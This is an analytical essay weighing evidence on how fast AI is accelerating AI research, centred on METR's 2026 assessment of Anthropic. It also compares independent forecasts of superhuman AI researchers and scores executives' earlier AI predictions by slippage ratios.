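METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most informative single piece of evidence about 2027, because public models show the pace of progress only after a delay. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for the eleven weeks ending October 29, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

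The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR compared the growth of Anthropic's scores since October 2025 with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged the recent rate to be "around twice" the earlier one, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

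The result depends on how METR handles the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap between this figure and the 1.9 for Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the apparent acceleration. Or other companies may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, in which case Anthropic's scores could be the better guide to real progress.

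A single jump followed by slower growth could also produce a steep line. In Anthropic's own analysis in the spring, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only about 1 point above it. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fit the points quite well. The difference matters for 2027 because a jump that came from one unusually large model may not happen again, while a steeper slope would continue to add points every month. The results for unreleased models in METR's data kept rising after Mythos, which counts against a jump alone.

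METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. With progress at 1.9 times the old rate, that would mean AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's contribution seems to have grown since then. Most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers, but METR saw some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

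Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. On average, those who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, twice the figure from a few months earlier. These ratings came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without AI. Even if the ratings were accurate, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for models to train. The measured doubling is a much better basis for a projection than the twelvefold figure.

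METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress within twelve months, such as a shortage of data, new methods, or compute for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but its view changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its current assessment. An outsider can take this as a reason not to assume a slowdown in 2027, though it is weak evidence that none will come.

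Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. thezvi reports that METR's full version ran to about 100 pages and that Anthropic cut the analysis of bottlenecks, among other material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify, but said that a full account of what was driving the speed-up risked helping other developers go faster.

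Some details make METR's estimate more credible. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Its staff had not expected a large acceleration, so they were not confirming a view they already held. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own team still disagreed about it. It gave reasons the estimate might be too high, including unusually slow growth at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, and reasons it might be too low, such as signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

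Anthropic's own numbers were close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and that one indicator in it implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier pace. If Anthropic had been exaggerating for publicity,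 it would probably not have given the public the lower figure in August.

### Evidence from messier work

METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks," where it is clear what the model should produce. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts the central finding but doubts how far it applies to more complex real-world work. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, would also have to do that work.

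OpenAI has published data on how its staff use AI for research, including a chart of the length of real tasks that the AI completes with 80 percent success. According to Ramez Naam, this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He concludes that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening every month.

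Four months is a short time for testing a growth rate. At a doubling time of four months, OpenAI's figure should have doubled between June and October, and at seven months it should have grown by about half. If it barely grew, that fits neither rate, but a few unusual weeks could have the same effect. The staff also choose which tasks to give the AI. They may give a new model harder and vaguer problems, which would hold down the success rate even though the model had improved. A benchmark doesn't have this problem, because its tasks stay the same.

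Naam's reading is nevertheless closer to what an employer wants to know, because the tasks are ones that somebody needed done and the 80 percent standard is nearer to what a business would accept. His findings are also compatible with METR's, since AI may be getting better at clearly defined problems twice as fast as before while the length of ordinary research work it can handle grows slowly. But METR studied Anthropic, while Naam relied mainly on OpenAI because Anthropic had not released comparable data. Until both companies publish the same measure, an outsider can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the kind of task and how much from the company.

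New mathematical proofs are the most striking results that AI companies can announce, and they lie at the well-specified end of the range of tasks. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the announced theorem. Specialists have to read a proof written in ordinary prose, which can take months. An outsider should count a result only after one of these checks, and should record separately who chose the problem and how many attempts failed. A verified proof of an open problem would be strong evidence for the mathematics part of Amodei's definition, but little evidence about whether the same system could run a laboratory or take over a month of an accountant's work.

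### A slow year, a year on trend and a fast year

The table extends both measures to the end of 2027. The 80% horizons are based on the assumption that the 50% horizon will stay five to ten times the 80% horizon, as it was for the three models above. Each range for the index covers projections from both starting points, 167 in September and 174 in November.

| | Slow year | Year on trend | Fast year |
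|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the horizon | 7 months | 4 to 4.3 months | 89 days |
| 50% horizon | about 130 hours | 470–600 hours | about 2,300 hours |
| 80% horizon | 12–24 hours | 45–115 hours | 230–440 hours |
| Yearly rise in the ECI | 8 points | 15 points | 21–28.5 points |
| ECI | 178–183 | 187–191 | 195–206 |

In the slow year, both measures return to roughly their pace before 2024. *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect this. Developers have gained a lot by moving compute into reinforcement learning, which used to get a small share. A company that uses 1 percent of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold by moving compute from other work. Once the share reaches 50 percent, it can at most double, and after that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total supply. The analysis, from early 2026, forecast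 that the slowdown would begin in 2026 or 2027. METR found faster progress at Anthropic and no strong diminishing returns, so the slowdown had not appeared there by October.

The fast-year projection multiplies the index's 15 points a year by METR's estimates of the acceleration, 1.4 for all developers and 1.9 for Anthropic alone. The result is approximate because Anthropic's index is not identical to Epoch's. It also assumes that the acceleration stays at its present level, so it will be too low if better models speed up research further.

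Forecasters have already underestimated one related trend. Researchers built a test suite called Think Fast to measure how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, their median prediction was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimate that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the tasks had become almost too easy for the model, but even the estimate's lower limit of 8 minutes is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

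The previous section's third criterion for powerful AI requires success on 16 out of 20 two-week projects, which amounts to 80 percent success on 80-hour tasks. Based on METR's curve, the system would succeed on 57 to 60 percent of such tasks in the slow year, clearly failing the criterion, and on 88 to 94 percent in the fast year, passing it. In a year on trend, it would succeed on 74 to 84 percent, so it could pass or fail.

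That applies to tasks like METR's. Real projects have vaguer goals, and if Naam is right about them, a year on trend would probably fall short. On the other hand, the starting value may be too low, because Mythos Preview's time horizon may have been well beyond 16 hours in March. All the figures also assume that companies keep training and releasing models at their usual pace.

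## Compare the independent forecasts

Forecasters outside the companies' management start from the same trends, then judge for themselves what a higher score or a longer time horizon would let AI do. Some also model how much AI will speed up AI research, which a straight-line extrapolation leaves out.

### What the AI Futures Project expects

The AI Futures Project gives dates for three milestones of increasing difficulty. The first is the automated coder, for which a company would give up its human software engineers. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, which exists when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Only TED-AI comes close to Amodei's powerful AI, but its definition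 doesn't require it to run laboratory equipment or exist in millions of copies.

The group's dates have moved in both directions within a year:

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Median three to five years later than in April 2025 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland, his co-author) |
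| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |

The move to later dates came mainly from a better model of how AI automates AI research, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The April move to earlier dates had several causes, including new data from METR that led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. A horizon that doubles every four months takes about six months to triple, so this revision, based on his opinion of a single model, moved his forecast for the milestone about half a year earlier.

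The dates moved only slightly earlier in August, then much earlier on November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November.

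Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The Business Times reported that the group had brought its timeline forward by five months, but that figure compares the research speed-up at Anthropic with the one in *AI 2027*. It means that AI was accelerating research in November 2026 as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get their new dates. One extrapolates the recent growth of AI's "research taste," its judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, and gives July or September 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Another uses the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation and gives late 2027. A third extrapolates the productivity gains that employees report and gives mid-2028.

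They also ran their main model with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs where the speed-up from AI reached 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs they had kept.

These methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. All the authors named METR's report as their biggest source. If the true acceleration is at the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, and AI again supplied 80 percent of the gain, AI's contribution was only 1.24 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.3). That would have surprised few people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

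Keeping only the runs that match has another weakness. If the model gave the observed result less than a 4 percent chance, some part of the model may be wrong, and the remaining runs may match for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for a fault but reached no firm conclusion. They had published in a hurry and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main result.

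### Other forecasters on the same report

thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50 percent, though not far under. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed development and there was still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thought many forecasters were catching up with evidence they should have used earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times for its speed-up.

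Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research organisation Forethought, considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He considers it only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability. For that to happen, better models must supply more research labour, the extra labour must produce still better models, and each round must come faster than the last even with a fixed amount of compute.

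Suppose, as an invented example, that the first ten-point improvement on the Epoch index takes eight months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The first five then take about 24 months. If good ideas become harder to find and each improvement instead takes a quarter longer than the last, the first five take about 66 months. The first improvement takes eight months in both cases, so its timing can't distinguish them. A forecaster could therefore be right about a superhuman researcher arriving in late 2027 and still be years too early about what follows.

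Several other people issued alarming statements in November, but their statements are not fully independent evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, METR's Ajeya Cotra, and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. It describes the people most worried about such risks as a small world in which, for instance, Cotra and Christiano are married. They read the same report and discuss it among themselves, so agreement among three of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers. Christiano's board seat also means he isn't entirely outside the companies' management.

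### The case for slower progress

The slow view has several separate arguments, and some are much more relevant to 2027 than others.

OpenAI's data may be the most direct challenge to the November forecasts. In the same month as METR's report, OpenAI published a study of its research that found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones. If AI were already doubling the pace of research wherever people used it heavily, OpenAI should have seen a larger increase. Defenders of the forecasts could reply that a superhuman researcher needs to appear at only one company, and that Anthropic may be ahead. But the forecasts would then depend on one company's data, most of which outsiders can't see.

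The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, suggest that much of the acceleration comes from faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR confidently ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so other inputs, such as data and staff, could still be a cause. If the economists are right, progress could stay fast in 2027 while the funding lasts, but that progress would not itself cause further acceleration.

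Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of AI forecasts, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Guardian, quotes him and Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report. Marcus has a point, since such a detailed scenario was unlikely to happen in full, but calling it fiction doesn't help an outsider predict which step will fail.

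Murray objected in January that AI's performance was uneven and that real-world inertia would delay any complete transformation of society. Inertia affects when companies adopt a capability, so it has little bearing on whether the capability exists in December 2027. Unevenness matters because a TED-AI has to be good at virtually everything. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) supports him on this point, estimating that AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times longer, and possibly more than 100 times longer, on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks.

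Experiments could also slow research down. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, pointed out that some experiments take weeks or months. If waiting for results takes up half of a project's time, an AI that does everything else instantly will only double the pace. METR tentatively expected no such bottleneck. An AI with better research taste could also learn as much from fewer experiments, which is why the AI Futures Project focuses so heavily on that skill.

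The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the cost of running AI on longer tasks is rising exponentially, and that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as people. A superhuman AI researcher might therefore exist for some time before it was worth using widely. If the price of a given level of ability fell by 90 percent a year, an AI that started at 100 times the cost of a person would cost the same as a person after two years. High costs may delay adoption by ordinary employers more than by AI companies. According to Mother Jones, many OpenAI employees already use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, so the company evidently accepts costs well above a salary.

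### Why one forecaster can say 2028 and another 2050

Two forecasters can give dates more than twenty years apart and agree about every event in between. An invented forecaster might hold all of these views at once:

| Question | Her median |
|---|---|
| When would an AI company rather lose its human researchers than its AI? | 2028 |
| When will AI match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks? | 2031 |
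| When will AI do most of the office work in rich countries? | 2039 |
| When will machines do every job, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people? | 2050 |

A newspaper would report 2028 if it asked her the first question and 2050 if it asked her the last, and it might describe either date as her prediction for "human-level AI."

A forecast's date also depends on its assumptions. A survey may ask when AI will reach a milestone, assuming it does so this century. If the median answer is 2050, but the same people give only a 70 percent chance that it happens this century, then they give a 35 percent chance that it happens by 2050. Their median without the assumption would be later. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and its date would also be later without that assumption.

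That condition may explain much of the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and thezvi. If "likely" in the group's forecast means 60 percent and thezvi's "under 50%" means 40 percent, they differ by 20 points. A one-in-five chance of a slowdown long enough to push a superhuman researcher past 2027 would lower the group's overall probability to 48 percent (0.8 × 60). If thezvi's figure already allowed for a slowdown, the gap would shrink to 8 points. If it didn't, his figure would fall to 32 percent and the gap would be 16 points.

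Naam disagrees with the forecasters more fundamentally, about what AI can do today. He estimates that AI succeeds four times out of five on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were unclear or impossible. He found that estimates derived from benchmark scores were about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

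To pass the test for long projects in the definition of powerful AI, a system must have an 80 percent success rate on 80 hours of work. The table applies both views to this test. It starts from each estimate in October 2026 and extends it at the three doubling times used earlier.

| Doubling time | From benchmark scores | From OpenAI's real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | July 2027 | October 2028 |
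| 4 months | November 2027 | July 2029 |
| 7 months | August 2028 | August 2031 |

If Naam's starting point is right, AI won't reach the 80-hour mark by the end of 2027 even at the fastest rate. But the lower starting point alone can't move the forecast from 2027 to 2050. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. The horizon on real tasks would have to double only about once every three years to reach 80 hours as late as 2050.

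Part of the gap may also come from which people AI is compared with. METR times people with general skills, and an expert in the field may work up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the speed of its own experts, and the full factor of ten applies, AI is only about 3.3 times worse on real tasks than the benchmarks imply, which is seven months of progress at the same rate. So the remaining disagreement is mostly about growth, and a few more months of data from OpenAI would help to settle it.

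### How these forecasters have done

Kokotajlo's best-known early success is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI hired him a year later. According to Astral Codex Ten, a reader could mistake the scenario for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years. This is good evidence that he understands where AI is heading, but weaker evidence about whether a milestone will come in 2027 or 2029, because a history can be reasonable overall and still misdate many events by a year or two.

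*AI 2027* can be tested more strictly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025, and their group estimated that events had moved at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI surpasses human level in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication in April 2025. At 65 percent of that pace, AI would reach that point after about 41 months, in September 2028.

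The overall grade combines very different results. Second Thoughts objected that it mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in the real world. AI companies' revenue had reached 80 percent of the prediction, but uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up work, had reached only 17 percent. If each figure is treated as a constant pace, AI would pass the human level in early 2028 based on revenue and in 2038 based on uplift. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

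Uplift matters most for predicting a superhuman researcher, and it is the measure that has changed most. In February the group estimated that uplift was far behind the scenario, but by November it calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead. Either AI became much more useful to researchers in 2026, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong. For a forecast of the next year, the group's record on benchmarks and revenue therefore deserves a fair amount of weight, but its record on research speed-ups deserves little.

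Nearly all of Greenblatt's recent errors underestimated AI progress. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but later forecast that it would be a good deal faster. He had also thought AI's time horizon would be about 4 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, and now estimates 20 times. An outsider might therefore adjust his older forecasts toward faster progress before using them, though someone who has just corrected a series of errors may overcorrect.

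One of those older forecasts will soon be ready to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6 percent chance that powerful AI, as it defines the term, would arrive by early 2027. The AI Futures Project gave TED-AI a much higher chance, 35 to 65 percent, but its deadline is most of a year later and it had evidence from 2026 that Greenblatt did not.

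Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by early 2027, Greenblatt's 6 percent forecast will score 0.06², or 0.0036, while a 50 percent forecast will score 0.25, so he will look far more accurate. But even if the true chance had been 20 percent, powerful AI would still have failed to arrive four times out of five, so one such success should raise an outsider's confidence in him only a little.

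Marcus and Murray gave no dates or probabilities in the statements quoted here, so their accuracy can't be scored. Murray said in January that many people had moved their timelines later over the past year, as the AI Futures Project had. Lifland's median for TED-AI went from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025, but less than a year later he considered a superhuman researcher likely in 2027. An employer who adopts the group's November probabilities for 2027 should expect the next update to change them, possibly by a lot, and should avoid commitments that only make sense if they stay the same.

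## Score the executives' earlier timelines

Many of the dates executives have given for AI progress have already passed, so an outsider can check how a speaker's earlier predictions turned out before relying on a new one.

The outsider first chooses which sources to search, such as all of a speaker's interviews, essays and earnings calls from 2024 and 2025, and then writes down every dated prediction in them. The list has to include the predictions that came true and the ones that were too cautious, because starting from the failures people remember would skew it toward failures.

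A prediction counts only if it was recorded before the event. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the transcript of a March talk, Amodei recalled expecting in 2019 that five years later AI models would earn billions of dollars and help with programming. Both happened, but without a record from 2019 nobody can check what he expected.

The outsider then grades each claim as the executive worded it. A claim that something "may" happen can't turn out to be wrong, so the executive shouldn't get full credit if it happens.

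When the event happens, the outsider also records the slippage ratio, which is the time the event took divided by the time predicted. If an executive expected something in six months and it took 18, the ratio is 3. A ratio below 1 means the event came early. An overdue event gets a minimum ratio, which rises every month until the event happens. Leaving these cases out would make the executive's record look better than it is, because the longest delays are the ones that haven't ended yet. Predictions that are not yet due, or whose outcome nobody can establish, go on a separate list.

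Ratios of 4 and 0.25 are errors of the same size in opposite directions, but their ordinary average is about 2.1, which would wrongly imply a habit of being late. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives 1. Recording the delay in months also helps, because a product that takes three months instead of one has the same ratio as a breakthrough that takes 30 years instead of ten.

### A case in full: 90 percent of the code

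In that March 2025 talk, Amodei answered a question about AI and jobs by describing a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code," though programmers would still decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure.

Amodei spoke on March 10, so the 90 percent forecast fell due between June 10 and September 10, 2025. It had a number and a date, but he didn't say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about employment in general, which suggests he meant all professional programming, and Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as covering "all the code produced." But Amodei introduced it with "what we are finding," which could refer to Anthropic's own experience.

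He also did not say what to count. A blogger who grades AI predictions every year on LessWrong, jessicata, marked the forecast false "in the relevant sense" and rejected lines of code as the measure. A commenter replied that lines were a fairly natural way to measure code.

When the deadline came, Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. About a month later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, and Amodei said that was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

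Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed even the narrower claim. It estimated, partly from private discussions with Anthropic employees, that AI wrote about 50 percent of merged lines, those added to a shared codebase. Only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. The share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 when counting all useful code, including scripts run only once.

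Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude's share of merged lines of code was more than 80 percent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's amended prospectus put Claude's share of contributions to its codebase at more than 90 percent in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

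Amodei had allowed three to six months, and September 2026 was 18 months after his prediction. The slippage ratio is therefore between 3 and 6 on the company-only reading.

This ratio depends on two figures that may not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a "contribution," which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and that no third party had verified the company's internal metrics. The method for measuring output per engineer also seems to have changed. Anthropic reported eight times the 2024 level for the second quarter of 2026 and more than 45 times for the third, and a real increase of more than fivefold in one quarter seems unlikely.

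The May figure could also be too low, because Anthropic could not trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than people. If Claude's true share passed 90 percent in June, the ratio would be 2.5 to 5. The share may have been near 90 percent after about seven months on the loosest count, which includes throwaway scripts, and the ratio would then be roughly 1.2 to 2.3. Merged lines are the better standard because they are closer to what people usually mean by code a programmer has written.

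Employees' impressions were a poor substitute for measurement. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, thought AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Four months later, the company's conservative count was only somewhat above 80 percent.

On the wider reading, the forecast had still not come true by September 2026:

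| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI wrote, by developers' own estimates | 22% in late 2025 | 51.9% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| AI-generated share of Google's new code | 50% in autumn 2025 | 75% in April 2026 |
| Share of pull requests on GitHub that AI agents started | 17% in March 2026 | Over 40% in September 2026 |
| AI agents' share of commits in a group of open-source projects | 1.6% in December 2025 | 6.7% in March 2026 |

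The developers' estimates come from DX (2025) and DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). DX sells tools for measuring programmers' work, and its later survey covered more than 400 companies. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives Google's figures. Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026) reports on pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covers commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history.

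None of these numbers directly measures AI's share of the world's code. GitHub's figure may underestimate AI-written code, because programmers can also use AI in pull requests they start themselves. The commit figure misses AI-written changes that carry no sign of an agent. DX treats its result as an estimate of how much work developers hand to AI, and warns that some developers may exaggerate if they think their employer rewards AI use.

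The company figures in Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* support the same conclusion. By the spring of 2026, the financial technology firm Chime claimed that AI wrote 84 percent of its code, Airbnb claimed 60 percent and Robinhood about 50 percent. Anthropic was the only company listed that claimed 90 percent or more.

### The same test for other speakers

The table shows scores for a sample of predictions by executives and companies, plus one by a researcher. "Above" before a ratio means that the predicted event had not happened by September 2026.

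| Speaker and date | Prediction | Outcome | Grade | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code in 3–6 months | Over 90% of contributions in September 2026 | Late | 3–6 |
| The same words, read as all code | AI writes 90% of code everywhere | Not reached by September 2026 | Missed | Above 3–6 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code in 12 months | Over 80% of merged lines at Anthropic after 14 months | Not scorable | None |
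| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic "may" reach AI safety level 3 in 2025 | Reached in May 2025 | Happened, but only a possibility | 0.2–0.3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Run-rate revenue of up to about $26 billion in 2026 | Over $65 billion by the end of July | Too cautious | Below 1 |
| Musk, for 2017 | Coast-to-coast autonomous drive | Deadline missed | Missed | Not established |
| Musk, for 2020 | A million robotaxis | Deadline missed | Missed | Not established |
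| Musk, 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false, according to jessicata | Missed | Not established |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | Disputed | Not scorable | None |
| Altman, April 2025 | GPT-5 in a few months | Released in August 2025 | Right | About 1 |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | AI writes most of the code for certain Meta projects in 12–18 months | No result established | Unresolved | None |
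| OpenAI, 2025 | Automated research intern by September 2026 | Declared met in September 2026 | Met by its own measurement | About 1 |
| Schrittwieser, 2025 | AI works alone for eight hours by mid-2026 | 12-hour horizon in February 2026, at 50% success | Early at 50% success | Below 1 |

Musk has the longest run of misses. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists six, including the two on self-driving cars in the table and a promise of an unsupervised robotaxi service in Austin, which started with safety drivers. His deadline for AI in general followed a different pattern, staying in place for about four years and moving only when it was close. In 2020 he expected "vastly smarter" AI within five years, and in 2024 he was still predicting 2025. During 2025 he said that superintelligence might arrive that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure."

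Altman's GPT-5 forecast was right, but OpenAI chooses when to release a model and what to call it. Delivering a product on time shows that a company can plan its releases, but it is little help in predicting when a capability that nobody knows how to build will arrive.

OpenAI's research intern raises a similar problem, because OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. An outsider should record the goal as met by OpenAI's own account and give it less weight than a result an independent evaluator confirmed. The goal was also much easier than the automated researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028, since people still directed the intern.

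Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted that AI would soon write "most of the code" for a group of projects that included Meta's coding agents, and said he didn't mean autocomplete. *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (Jacobs) describes Meta's internal targets for the first half of 2026. Some teams wanted 65 percent of their engineers to use AI for more than 75 percent of their committed code. If all engineers on a team write equal amounts, the team could meet this target with AI writing as little as about 49 percent of its code (0.65 × 0.75), just short of "most." We also can't tell from a target what the teams achieved, so the prediction remains unresolved.

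Anthropic's forecast of its own revenue is the clearest case of excessive caution. *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (The Tech Portal, 2025) reports that the company expected its run-rate to reach about $26 billion at best in 2026. *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (CNA, 2026) puts the July run-rate at more than $65 billion, a figure it attributes to one unnamed Reuters source. That is two and a half times the optimistic forecast, with five months of the year left.

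Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, expected AI to work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Judged by the 50% horizon, he was also too cautious, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February. But its 80% horizon was only 70 minutes, so the prediction had not yet come true at that success rate.

The safety-level prediction also came true. Anthropic uses level 3 for models that could give an unskilled person serious help with weapons such as biological ones. Amodei said in March 2025 that the company might reach level 3 that year, and Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 models required the classification in May. This success deserves little weight because Amodei had only said "may" and Anthropic itself decides which models belong in level 3.

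### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Published lists of failed predictions usually leave out the speaker's correct ones. Keenable gathered 44 missed predictions by 30 people. Musk had the most, with six, and Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg had two each. These counts can't show who is less reliable, because they don't include how many predictions each person made. If one executive missed two of four dated predictions and another missed two of 40, each would have two misses on Keenable's list, even though the first was wrong half the time and the second 5 percent of the time.

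Only two of Keenable's 44 misses were too pessimistic, but the list includes only missed deadlines, so it doesn't show that people who talk about AI are almost always too optimistic. A cautious forecast, such as Anthropic's revenue goal, can be badly wrong without missing a deadline. A broader list can still have a selection problem. jessicata included correct predictions, such as one by Gary Marcus about how few of a set of hard tasks any single AI system would solve by the end of 2025, but still warned that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

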